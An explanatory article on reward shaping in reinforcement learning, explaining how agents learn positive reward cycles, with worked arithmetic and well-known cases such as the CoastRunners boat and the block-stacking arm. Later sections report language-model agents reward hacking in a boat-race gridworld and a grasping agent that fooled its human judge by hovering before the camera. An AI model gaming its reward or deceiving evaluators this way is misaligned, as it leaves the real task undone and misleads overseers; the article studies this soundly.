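# Hand-designed and learned reward shaping in reinforcement learning, and the problem of positive reward cycles

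## Rewards, subtasks and what is being compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and a person normally writes the rule that produces it. In many tasks, the natural rule gives a reward only when the task is complete, such as when a robot has put a cup on a shelf. Learning from so little feedback can take a very long time, so since the 1990s designers have added smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Algorithms have since taken over part of the work of designing these rewards, and in some systems nearly all of it.

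A common failure of shaping is that the program learns to collect the small rewards over and over, and either leaves the task undone or takes far longer than it should. Hand-designed and learned rewards usually differ in more than their origin, most importantly in whether the program can collect the same reward twice. A fair comparison has to separate these differences to determine whether human design causes the failure and whether learned rewards avoid it.

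### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to a terminal one. An untrained agent may never reach a terminal state, so experimenters usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, called the episode cap.

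The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less. If rₖ is the reward that arrives k steps from now, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two roles for it. When γ is below 1 and rewards are limited in size, the return stays finite even in a task that never ends. Early reward also counts for more than late reward, which gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Each additional step reduces the reward's value by only about 1%, so a small extra reward can easily outweigh the incentive to finish sooner. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

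### The office task

Researchers have for years used a simulated office to test agents on tasks with several steps. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe it as a grid on which the agent moves one square at a time in four directions. The agent picks up coffee or mail by stepping on the square marked for it, and delivers it by stepping into the office. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2024) use a version in which the agent must fetch both coffee and mail, in either order, and then go to the office. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it arrives with both and 0 on every other step.

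That 1 is the task reward, written R, which defines success at the task itself. It is sparse, meaning it is zero on almost every step. Han and colleagues describe an episode in which the agent reaches the coffee at step 9, the mail at step 15 and the office at step 27. With γ = 0.99, the return from the start is 0.99²⁷, or about 0.76. A 40-step trip would return about 0.67. An agent that finds the coffee and the mail but then wanders until the cap gets 0, the same as an agent that makes no progress at all.

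This last equality makes learning slow. The agent improves by doing more of what led to higher returns and less of what led to lower ones. At the start, when its moves are close to random, nearly every return is 0, so the agent has few differences to learn from. Agents built on language models have the same difficulty. *Tev* (2026), on long workflows for such agents, reports a case in which the final reward was 0 on all 192 attempts. The training method learns from differences in reward between attempts in the same group, and none of the 24 groups contained a difference. *Bench2Robust* (2026), on agents that use software tools, finds that 38% of its training tasks would show no variation in reward without the partial credit that its designers wrote in.

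The agent's position alone cannot determine the reward. An agent one square from the office is in the same position whether or not it has been to the coffee machine, but its next step earns 1 in one case and 0 in the other. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) makes this point about a simpler version of the task, with coffee only. The state therefore needs to include a record of which subtasks the agent has done. Han, Dastani and Wang, in *Learning Reward Structure with Subtasks in Reinforcement Learning*, report that algorithms without such a record fail to learn the best policy in tasks of this kind. The record also matters for loops.

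### Adding a reward for the subtasks

Suppose the designer of the office task adds 0.1 for picking up the coffee and 0.1 for picking up the mail. These are subtask rewards, payments for completing an intermediate step. They are one kind of shaping reward, written F, and the agent now trains on the sum of the two:

R′ = R + F

An episode in which the agent finds the coffee at step 9 and achieves nothing else now returns 0.09 rather than 0, so the agent can learn the way to the coffee machine long before it first completes the task. The return of the 27-step episode also rises, from 0.76 to about 0.94, but this matters little.

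The agent trains on R + F, but the designer judges it on R alone. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) centers on this arrangement and uses the word "shaping" only for it. A learned reward that replaces R is a different mechanism, and guarantees about shaping do not automatically apply to it.

"0.1 for the coffee" is not yet a complete rule. The designer could give the reward every time the agent steps on the coffee square, or only the first time in each episode. *ELLA* (2021), a method that gives bonuses for simple instructions within a larger one, limits each instruction's bonus to once per episode to prevent cycles. The designer could also assign every state a number, its potential, that estimates how close the state is to success, and reward the agent with the (discounted) change in that number. The agent then loses the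 reward it gained if the potential falls back. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that lack this form.

A positive reward cycle is a sequence of steps that the agent can repeat, returning to the state it started from with a net gain in reward each time. Under the pay-every-time rule, the agent in the office can collect 0.1 every two steps by stepping off the coffee square and back on. Whether this beats finishing the task depends on the sizes of the rewards, on γ and on the cap. Under the pay-once rule, the same walk is not a cycle, provided that the state records that the bonus was collected, because the agent can never return to a state in which it is still unclaimed. A designer wants a progress reward that adds up to zero around every closed loop, which *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that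 work from images, calls loop-neutral.

### Who supplies what

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that for artificial agents, "someone must program those reward functions." How much of this work a person does varies widely, so "hand-designed" and "learned" are better understood as two ends of a range. A reward for intermediate steps has at least four ingredients, and methods differ in which ones they automate.

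| Arrangement | Which subtasks exist | Their order | Size of each reward | Form of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes everything | Person | Person, often only implicitly | Person | Person |
| A person writes a reward machine | Person | Person, explicitly | Person | Person |
| An algorithm learns the order | Person | Algorithm | Person, or taken from the task reward | Person |
| An algorithm learns the weights | Person | Person | Algorithm | Person |
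| An algorithm learns the whole function | Algorithm, usually with no explicit list | Algorithm | Algorithm | Algorithm, within limits that a person sets |
| A language model writes the code | Language model | Language model | Language model | Language model, under a person's instructions |

The top two rows differ only in how much the person writes down. A reward machine is a finite-state automaton, a small diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. It records which subtasks are done and which reward comes next, and the learning algorithm can read the order of the subtasks from it.

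In the row where an algorithm learns the order, Han and colleagues still supply the list of subtasks (coffee, mail, office) and a detector for when the agent has completed one. They also chose a reward of 1 for each subtask reached, but this reward trains a separate low-level policy and is never added to the task reward, so it is not shaping in Bahrpeyma's sense. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an algorithm infers the whole reward machine for several office tasks while the agent is learning them.

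People still design part of the reward in the bottom row. In *RDA* (2026), a language model receives the task instruction, the environment's code and an image, lists the subtasks in order, and then writes the reward function. But people have already put the success condition in that code, and they use the prompt to request a large, one-time reward on success.

Some methods fit no row. In *ELLA*, learned classifiers decide when the agent has completed a simple instruction and whether that instruction is relevant to the larger task, but a person set the bonus and its cap. *Bench2Robust* uses a hand-written formula that sets the whole reward to zero once the agent makes four identical calls to a tool, so the simplest kind of repetition gets no reward. A hand-designed reward is therefore not always one that an agent can farm. If an experimenter compared a hand-designed bonus that the agent can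 collect repeatedly with a learned potential, and found fewer loops with the learned one, the cause could be either whether the reward was hand-designed or learned, or the form of the reward. The experimenter would have to hold one of these fixed to find out which was responsible.

### Four ways to distort an episode

Long episodes and unfinished tasks can have several causes, and the positive reward cycle is only the best known.

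An agent repeats a loop when it can earn the same reward again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, warns of web agents that are rewarded for each form field they fill in, so they learn to fill in fields repeatedly and never complete the task.

An agent lingers in a good state when it is rewarded at every step for how far along it is, even if it hasn't moved. *ViStep-RL* proves this in one line: an agent standing still at a progress level φ above zero earns φ on every step.

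An agent delays the end of an episode when ending it brings a penalty. Discounting alone is enough to cause this, because at γ = 0.99 a final penalty of 1 is discounted to 0.86 after 15 steps and to 0.84 after 17.

An agent completes subtasks without finishing the task when it learns only the rewarded early steps. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that had to pick up an axe and then hunt a deer, with a one-time bonus for picking up the axe. The agent picked it up and then stood still for the rest of its 100 steps. Rewarding a subtask only once fixes the coffee-square problem, but it didn't help here because the agent wasn't repeating a rewarded step. Han and colleagues found a related problem in an office task with four packages, where the environment rewarded individual packages as well as the full set. The competing algorithms learned to collect single packages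 instead of all four.

Episode length is a poor guide to which of these has happened, and much simpler things also affect it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a constant positive reward on every step makes the longest possible episode the best one, while a constant negative reward makes the shortest one best.

### Speed, the best policy and actual behaviour

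People often conflate three questions about shaping: whether the extra reward speeds up learning, whether it changes which policy is best, and what the agent does once training is over.

Speed here means how much experience the agent needs before it does well on R. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the gain from shaping through what they call a reward horizon, which concentrates the agent's exploration on a critical subset of the states. The best policy is determined mathematically by the rewards and the environment, so one can identify it without training an agent. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, asks when an optimal policy for the task with R + F is also optimal for the task with R. Bahrpeyma observes that theory has established answers to this question but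 offers much less on speed.

Preserving the best policy does not guarantee much faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) tested potential-based shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, on a humanoid robot. The robot learned only marginally faster than with ordinary shaping, but potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

Neither answer determines what the trained agent will do, because training stops after a finite time and rarely ends at the best policy. The agent may never find a profitable loop that exists, or it may stall after collecting a bonus even where finishing would have paid more. The only way to find out is to watch the agent and score it on the task reward. *Tev* sensibly reports only how often agents pass a strict final check, since its progress reward, as the paper acknowledges, is not of the kind that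 preserves the best policy. It compares these agents with others trained on the same tasks with the final reward alone. A pass rate would reveal an agent that gives up the task to collect progress reward, but experimenters also have to report episode lengths to reveal one that circles for a while and then finishes.

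## Reports of agents that circled or stalled to collect reward

Many warnings about reward shaping trace back to a few reports of individual agents. One of the earliest describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on roughly half of each circle, while approaching the goal, and lost nothing on the other half. Klassen quotes the two researchers as admitting that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

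The bicycle's circling is a positive reward cycle in the strict sense, although the reward was for progress rather than for completing a subtask. Randløv and Alstrøm could have removed the cycle by penalizing the agent for riding away from the goal as much as they rewarded it for riding closer. A bicycle that keeps circling never reaches the goal, so the episode lasts until the bicycle falls over or someone stops it.

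The soccer robot example, which Ng, Harada and Russell describe alongside the bicycle, is closer to the coffee square in the office task. The designers wanted the robot to score goals, and they added a reward for getting to the ball. According to *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. The reward was for a subtask, and the robot could collect it any number of times. Parr doesn't give the reward sizes or episode lengths, so this is more of an anecdote than a result.

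A hand-written reward for getting near the ball does not have to end this way. Andre and Teller, who evolved a team of soccer programs, also rewarded it, but they ranked it last in a list where each item counted for more than all the items below it combined. Outscoring the opponent came first. Each item had its own decimal place, and the lowest was worth less than a thousandth, so staying near the ball for the whole game could not make up for a loss.

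### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

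The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) instead use the boat as an example of badly designed reward shaping. The agent "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks", which changed the best policy from racing to circling.

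The two accounts imply different repairs. According to OpenAI, the score was the whole reward, with no separate shaping reward, and circling was a very good way to maximise it. Removing the points for targets would leave no reward, so someone would first have to write one for finishing the race. According to DeepMind, the task reward is for finishing the race and the points for targets are a shaping reward added to it, so the designer could keep those points as guidance by turning them into a difference of potentials.

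OpenAI's account is first-hand, so it is the better one to rely on. It also makes the case weaker evidence about shaping than its fame suggests, because game designers wrote the scoring rule for human players, not to help a learning algorithm reach the finish line. The loop is real on either account, because the targets reappear. OpenAI reports scores but not episode lengths.

### The arm that would not finish its stack

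In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022), Anca, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack three cubes, writing all the rewards by hand. The arm received 150 for completing the task and a one-time bonus of 150 for each subgoal. On every step it also received a penalty that grew with the distance from the cubes to their targets and from the gripper to the cubes. The researchers first rewarded the arm for placing only one cube, then added the next once it succeeded 90% of the time.

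One-time bonuses rule out the soccer robot's trick, but the arm found two others. It used a single cube to collect all three bonuses, presumably because the rule did not check which cube had arrived at a target. When the task called for two cubes, the arm placed the first correctly and then used the second to push the first out of place, which kept the episode from ending.

Anca and colleagues trace this second trick to how they gathered training data. Their algorithm updates the policy after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Once the arm can finish early, one horizon covers the end of one episode and the start of the next. A new episode begins with the cubes far from their targets, so its first steps bring heavy penalties, which the arm avoided by not finishing the old episode. This made episodes longer, but the arm did not need to collect any bonus twice, so there was no positive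 reward cycle.

The researchers responded by raising the bonuses for subgoals and for the whole task. But when they set the bonuses too high, the arm threw the cubes towards the targets without building a tower.

They also varied the episode cap and the horizon in runs with two cubes and 3 billion training steps. In some of these runs, they raised one or both from 50 to 100 when they added the second cube.

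| Episode cap | Horizon | Success rate | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 58 |
| 50, then 100 | 50, then 100 | 67% | 62 |
| 100 | 50, then 100 | 71% | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 0% | 100 |

The longer averages could come entirely from failed episodes, which always run to the cap, rather than from stalling. If 33% of the episodes in the second row lasted 100 steps, the successful ones averaged about 43 steps, compared with about 53 in the first row, even though the second row's overall average was longer. In the last row, the horizon was probably too short for the arm to solve the task, and it learned nothing useful. The ablation is good evidence that the horizon affects whether the arm learns the task. But it did not count how often the arm pushed a cube aside, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to that trick.

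### The boat race as a grid world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreates the CoastRunners problem in a form small enough to work out by hand. A boat moves one square at a time around a small ring-shaped track. It earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters one of four arrow squares in the clockwise direction, and it loses 1 on every step. The designers want the boat to sail laps, so they also keep a hidden score equal to its clockwise movement minus its counter-clockwise movement.

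The boat can also step off an arrow square and back on. Every two steps then bring a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2, so the boat earns as much as it would by doing laps. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to move back and forth instead of completing the race. They attribute this to the reward not being potential-based. Each episode lasts 100 steps whatever the boat does, so the loop cannot lengthen it. The harm is that the boat makes no progress around the track, which shows only in the hidden score.

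*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), a paper about finding other solutions near a trained network, uses the same grid and comes close to a controlled comparison of two hand-written rewards. An agent trained on the arrow reward alone discovers the back-and-forth trick. The paper's ten starting agents were therefore trained on the hidden score, and they behaved well. The hidden score subtracts for every counter-clockwise move, so stepping back cancels the gain from stepping forward, which doesn't happen with the arrow reward.

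### Language models in the same boat

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grid to text and had language models steer for up to 50 steps. The first models they tested had no training on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two squares, even after its written reasoning mentioned that it had been oscillating. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps and came close to the maximum hidden score of about 50.

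Çağatan and Zhao count GPT-5-mini's loop as reward hacking, but it looks more like confusion. Their prompt showed the model the grid and the moves it could make, but did not tell it what earned reward. GPT-5-mini also collected only about 9 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking collected 24 by doing the task properly.

Their training experiments are much better evidence. They trained four smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the visible reward. Before training, all four scored well below zero on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, all four stepped back and forth on a single arrow square. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 with a hidden score near 0. The researchers had to stop the largest model's run before it had fully settled.

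Çağatan and Zhao attribute the looping to a failure of exploration, saying that the models found the loop immediately and never tried a lap. That may well be what happened, but more exploration would not obviously have helped. The maximum reward in 50 steps is 25 for both looping and completing laps, so a model that tried both would not have found laps more rewarding.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash sailed laps by default in a similar grid. Gallego then had the models review their own episodes and rewrite their own instructions, with the visible reward as the only feedback. After three rounds, Claude's median visible reward was −5, compared with 10 without the reviews, and its hidden score was −10, compared with 20. Gallego calls this reward hacking too, even though the visible reward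 fell. The experiment used only three random seeds, and at least one of them still produced perfect laps.

### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases differ on nearly every point that matters for comparing hand-designed and learned rewards, although people often cite them together as if they were the same failure.

| Case | Who wrote the reward | For a subtask? | True loop? | Longer episodes? |
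|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | The researchers | No, for progress | Yes | Yes, by implication |
| Soccer robot | The designers | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| CoastRunners | The game's designers | In effect | Yes | Not reported |
| One cube, three bonuses | The researchers | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Cube pushed aside | The researchers | Partly; the gain came from avoiding penalties | No | Yes |
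| Grid-world boat race | The researchers, as a deliberate trap | In effect | Yes | No, the length is fixed |

Either the bicycle or the CoastRunners boat is enough to show that ordinary learning algorithms can find unintended loops that collect reward. The block-stacking arm and the agent that picked up its axe and stood still went wrong even with one-time bonuses.

These reports can't be used to estimate how often shaped agents circle or stall, because nobody keeps a matching list of shaped agents that simply learned the task. Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples of agents that met the letter of their objective but missed its purpose, drawing on existing lists and contributions from other researchers. Only some of these examples involve loops, and people send in the failures that surprised them. A person wrote the reward in every row of the table, but that is little evidence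 that hand-written rewards are especially prone to this problem, since people also wrote the rewards for a great many agents that worked.

The cases provide even less evidence about whether a learned reward would have done better. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but it reported no test. It also warned that a reward inferred from other games could itself be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which a learned reward failed. A simulated hand, trained on human judgements of its grasping, learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging it. That agent had a different task and no loop to exploit, so its failure does not settle the comparison either.

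## When a repeated subtask reward is worth more than finishing

Before training an agent, a designer can calculate whether it would gain more from repeating a loop than from finishing the task. The calculation requires the reward from one trip round the loop, the number of steps in the loop, the discount factor and the value of finishing.

### What counts as a cycle

A loop back to the same state is a positive reward cycle when its discounted reward, L, is greater than zero. If the loop has k steps and the agent receives r₁ on the first, r₂ on the second and so on, then

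L = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏrₖ

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this a positive circuit.

As with the coffee bonus, the state has to include whatever makes the reward available again. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) calls a subgoal "one-way" if the agent can reach it at most once per episode. In its Pacman example, the player can cross the same square many times, but an eaten food pellet never comes back, so the player can't return to a state in which that pellet is still there.

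Whether an agent can collect a subtask reward repeatedly can depend on small details of the environment. In the grid tasks that Zhai and colleagues built, an agent that picks up a key cannot put it down, so it can earn the bonus for picking it up only once. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used a similar key-and-door task in which the agent can drop the key, and some agents dropped it and picked it up again for reward.

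When the same action can have different outcomes, a loop is no longer a fixed path, so the condition has to hold on average. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2017), which works with costs instead of rewards, rules out any "negative cost transition cycle" from the start. An agent could repeat such a cycle to lower its expected cost without limit, so there would be no finite best value.

### Without discounting, any positive loop delays the end

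Klassen illustrates the problem with a short chain of squares. The agent starts at the left end, and the goal is four steps to the right. Each of the first three steps gives a reward of −1, and the fourth, into the goal, gives 100. To guide the agent, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three steps to the right before the goal. Those steps now give 2 each, so walking straight to the goal gives a total of 3 × 2 + 100 = 106.

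A step to the left still gives a reward of −1 and no bonus. A step right and a step back therefore give a total of 2 − 1 = 1 and return the agent to where it began. Under an episode cap of 1,000 steps, it can make 498 of these round trips and then walk to the goal in the last four steps, for a return of 498 + 106 = 604. A larger goal reward doesn't remove the incentive to delay. Even if the goal reward were a million, the agent would collect it either way and would still gain 498 more by making the round trips first.

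With no cap and γ = 1, the loop's return is infinite. Knox and Stone conclude that the best policy then never reaches the goal, however large the goal reward is. Laud and DeJong avoid infinite returns by judging each policy on a fixed number of actions, which is in effect a cap. But a cap only limits how long the agent loops, and the agent may still never reach the goal. It can time its finish only if it observes how many steps are left. Otherwise it has to choose between always looping, which returns 500 here, and always heading for the goal, which returns 106.

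### The tipping point with discounting

With γ below 1, a small enough loop is no longer worth the wait. Let V be the value of finishing from the current state by the best direct route. If the agent first goes once round a loop of k steps, it collects L and then finishes k steps later than it could have, for a total of L + γᵏV. This beats V when

L > (1 − γᵏ)V

The right-hand side is what the agent loses by finishing k steps late. If one loop is worth taking, so is the next, because the agent is back in the same state with the same choice. Looping forever is worth L/(1 − γᵏ), which exceeds V under the same condition. No discount factor makes looping three times and then finishing the task the best policy, unless something changes between loops, such as the time left before the cap.

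If γ = 0.99 and the goal gives a reward of 1 on the fifth step, going straight to the goal has value V = 0.99⁵ = 0.951. Completing a ten-step loop first delays the goal reward and reduces its value by (1 − 0.99¹⁰) × 0.951 = 0.091. If the loop gives a bonus b on its last step, that bonus is worth 0.99¹⁰ × b = 0.904b, so looping first is better when b exceeds 0.091/0.904, or about 0.10.

| Bonus per loop | Finish now | Loop once, then finish | Loop for ever |
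|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.951 | 0.941 | 0.851 |
| 0.11 | 0.951 | 0.960 | 1.040 |
| 0.20 | 0.951 | 1.041 | 1.892 |

A tenth of the goal's reward is a common size for a subtask bonus, and most loops are shorter than ten steps. In the office task, the agent can leave the coffee square and return in two steps. At step 9 of the episode described earlier, it has just reached the coffee, with the mail six steps away (worth 0.1) and the office eighteen steps away (worth 1). Finishing is then worth about 0.93. Looping is worth more than that if the coffee bonus is repeatable and above 0.019, and the designer's bonus of 0.1 is more than five times this threshold.

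A lower discount factor would not fix the office task, because it would shrink the value of the distant office much faster than the value of the coffee two steps away. With these distances and bonuses, the loop has a higher return than finishing at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

Zhai and colleagues give a much more lopsided example. The goal is worth 10, an intermediate square gives 100 on every arrival, γ is 0.9, and the agent can "arrive" again by bumping into a wall. The best policy is to stay there. By the condition, the designer would have had to cut the bonus to 1 or less, because anything higher is enough to hold the agent in a one-step loop when the goal is worth at most 10. They advise keeping repeatable rewards small relative to the goal, and they find this pattern in the hand-written rewards for an agent that played the video game Dota 2. Winning was worth 5, and destroying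 a tower, which can be destroyed only once, was worth between 2.25 and 4.5. The repeatable rewards were 0.002 for experience points and 0.006 for gold.

The same arithmetic applies to learned rewards. Knox and Stone asked people to teach a simulated robot to cross a 30-square grid by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment, and an algorithm fitted a reward function to the key presses. Of the 42 learned functions, 35 contained a positive reward cycle. People tend to give more reward than punishment, but half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still produced a function with such a cycle. At γ = 0.99, a loop that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, and a trainer may struggle to make the goal worth more. These functions were the agent's entire reward, not an addition to a task reward, so the proportion with cycles does not carry over directly to shaping.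 The result does show that learning a reward from people does not by itself remove loops.

### Waiting, delaying and stopping short

An agent that is rewarded on every step for being in a good state can collect that reward by standing still, which is a loop of one step. With k = 1 the condition becomes L > (1 − γ)V, so at γ = 0.99 a reward just above 0.01V per step is enough to stop the agent from finishing. *ViStep-RL* analyzes the same effect for a fixed number of steps. A subtask completed early is rewarded again on every remaining step, so the incentive to hold on to partial progress grows with the length of the episode. Suppose a task has five equal subtasks and completing the last one ends the episode. An agent that has finished four earns 0.8 per step by waiting, so two steps of waiting earn 1.6, which is more than the final reward of 1.

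Zhai and colleagues tested a reward of this kind in Pacman. Agents that received 1 for each pellet, 10 for winning and −10 for losing won 98.4% of their games after 2,500 training episodes. When the agents also received 1 for every step they survived, they won only 12.9%, because they focused on dodging the ghost instead of eating pellets. Their win rate was still rising when training stopped, so slower learning may explain some of the gap.

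A learned reward can create the same incentive for agents that imitate an expert. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyse a method in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. In their idealised version, each expert step gives a fixed reward and every other step gives none. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and get that reward once more, or it can step away for no reward, then take an expert step back and get the same reward one step later. So L = γV and k = 2, and looping yields more than finishing when γ > 1 − γ², which is true for any γ above about 0.618. Knox and Stone note that designers who program a reward rarely choose a γ below 0.9. If the classifier instead gives each non-expert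 step a penalty as large as the reward for an expert step, the loop has a negative return at any γ below 1.

Many imitation algorithms treat the end of an episode as worth zero, so an agent that finishes gives up all the positive reward it could have gone on collecting. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) raises the value of finishing by learning a reward for the finished state and counting it as if the agent kept receiving it forever. Jena and colleagues object that this does not separate success from failure when an episode can end in several ways. In their grid tasks with more than one ending, the method settled on poor policies.

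When the only way to end the episode brings a penalty, V and the right-hand side of the condition are both negative. A loop with zero reward then satisfies the condition for any γ below 1. With a penalty of 1 due on the fifth step and γ = 0.99, the agent would accept a ten-step loop with a reward as low as −0.091. Without discounting, postponing the penalty gains nothing by itself, but an agent that reaches the cap first may avoid the penalty altogether.

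A penalty on the way to the goal can have the same effect. In another example from Zhai and colleagues, the goal gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent must cross a penalty square to reach the goal. The best policy crosses the square if the penalty is 1 but avoids it if the penalty is 10, because the discounted goal reward is then smaller than the penalty.

Steady penalties have the opposite effect and shorten episodes. Jena and colleagues trained agents with a classifier that could not tell good steps from bad, so every step received the same penalty. The agents still learned the simpler grid tasks, since reaching the goal was the only way to end the penalties. In tasks where failure also ended the episode, a reward that was always negative led agents to fail.

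In the last distortion, the agent collects the subtask rewards and leaves the task unfinished. Once it has taken every bonus, standing still is worth 0 and finishing is worth V. If V is positive, the best policy is to finish, and an agent that stops anyway has not learned that policy. Stopping is best only when the penalties for the remaining steps outweigh the reward for the goal, or when reaching the goal would end the agent's access to something better. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding intermediate steps only if the model also reaches the real goal, which removes any gain from stopping short. The model could still repeat a step many times and then finish, unless the designer also limited how often the step earns a reward.

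### When the agent can collect each bonus only once

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a one-time milestone bonus cannot accumulate through looping, but can still change which route the agent prefers. The agent gains from a detour when the discounted bonuses exceed the value lost by reaching the goal later.

Zhai and colleagues measured this in a grid with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The agent received a reward of 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened, once per episode. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. With a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the trained agents all took 24 steps and collected 12 in bonuses. With a goal reward of 1,000, they averaged 12.2 steps and about 4.5 in bonuses. Both results are consistent with the discounting, since arriving 12 steps later lowers the discounted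 goal reward by about 2 when the reward is 10 and by about 200 when it is 1,000, while the longer route adds roughly 8 in bonuses before discounting.

These agents always reached the goal but took twice as long as necessary, which a success rate would not show. They never repeated a rewarded step, but an experimenter who saw only the doubled episode length might well blame a reward cycle.

*ELLA* caps its bonus for each instruction and subtracts the collected bonuses at the end of a successful episode. A successful route then has the same return as it would without shaping, so a detour to collect more bonuses no longer increases the return. But an agent that fails the task keeps its bonuses, so finishing gives a higher return only if the bonuses total less than the discounted task reward.

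| Distortion | When it is the best policy | Does it survive one-time bonuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a loop of k steps | L > (1 − γᵏ)V | No, if the state records what the agent has collected |
| Waiting in a paid state | Payment per step above about (1 − γ)V | No, if each level of progress pays once |
| Delaying a final loss | V is negative and waiting is cheap or free | Yes |
| Taking a detour for a bonus | The bonus exceeds the cost of finishing later | Yes |
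| Stopping after the last bonus | Finishing costs more than it brings | Yes |

### What an agent learns can differ from what pays

The conditions above describe the best policy, but a trained agent may never find a loop that would increase its return, especially a long one that requires an unlikely series of moves. Near the tipping point, the gain from looping is also small. In the ten-step example with a bonus of 0.11, one trip round the loop raises the return by less than 0.01, which ordinary variation between episodes can easily hide.

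An agent can also behave well at first and find the loop later. Knox and Stone trained agents on 19 reward functions learned from people, in a task where a car rocks back and forth between two hills to climb out. With γ = 1, performance generally started well and then collapsed at a different time for each function, so an experimenter who stopped training early could have judged some of these rewards safe. By the end of 4,000 episodes, all 19 agents had the worst possible score, reaching the 400-step cap, as did 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99.

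Agents also learn loops that return less than finishing the task, and Metoyer's experiment with the key is the clearest case. The agent had three "needs" that grew at every step: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Its extra reward was the decrease in total need, so each new pick-up added reward, while the growth of the needs subtracted it. At the fastest growth rate, nine agents learned to repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again. Metoyer later calculated that these agents' average discounted return was −0.936. On each of 200 layouts, a route that solved the task would have returned at least 0.966.

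A single repeat was often worthwhile, since the best solving route that Metoyer found included one drop and re-grab on 199 of the 200 layouts. This does not contradict the rule that if one loop increases the return, so does the next, because that rule requires the agent to come back to the same state, and here its other needs had grown in the meantime. The agents kept repeating long after it had stopped increasing their return. The calculation assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the real agents saw only a small area around them, but no failed episode came close to the return for solving. The habit also depended on the task, as it appeared and then faded during training in a second grid that had a corridor.

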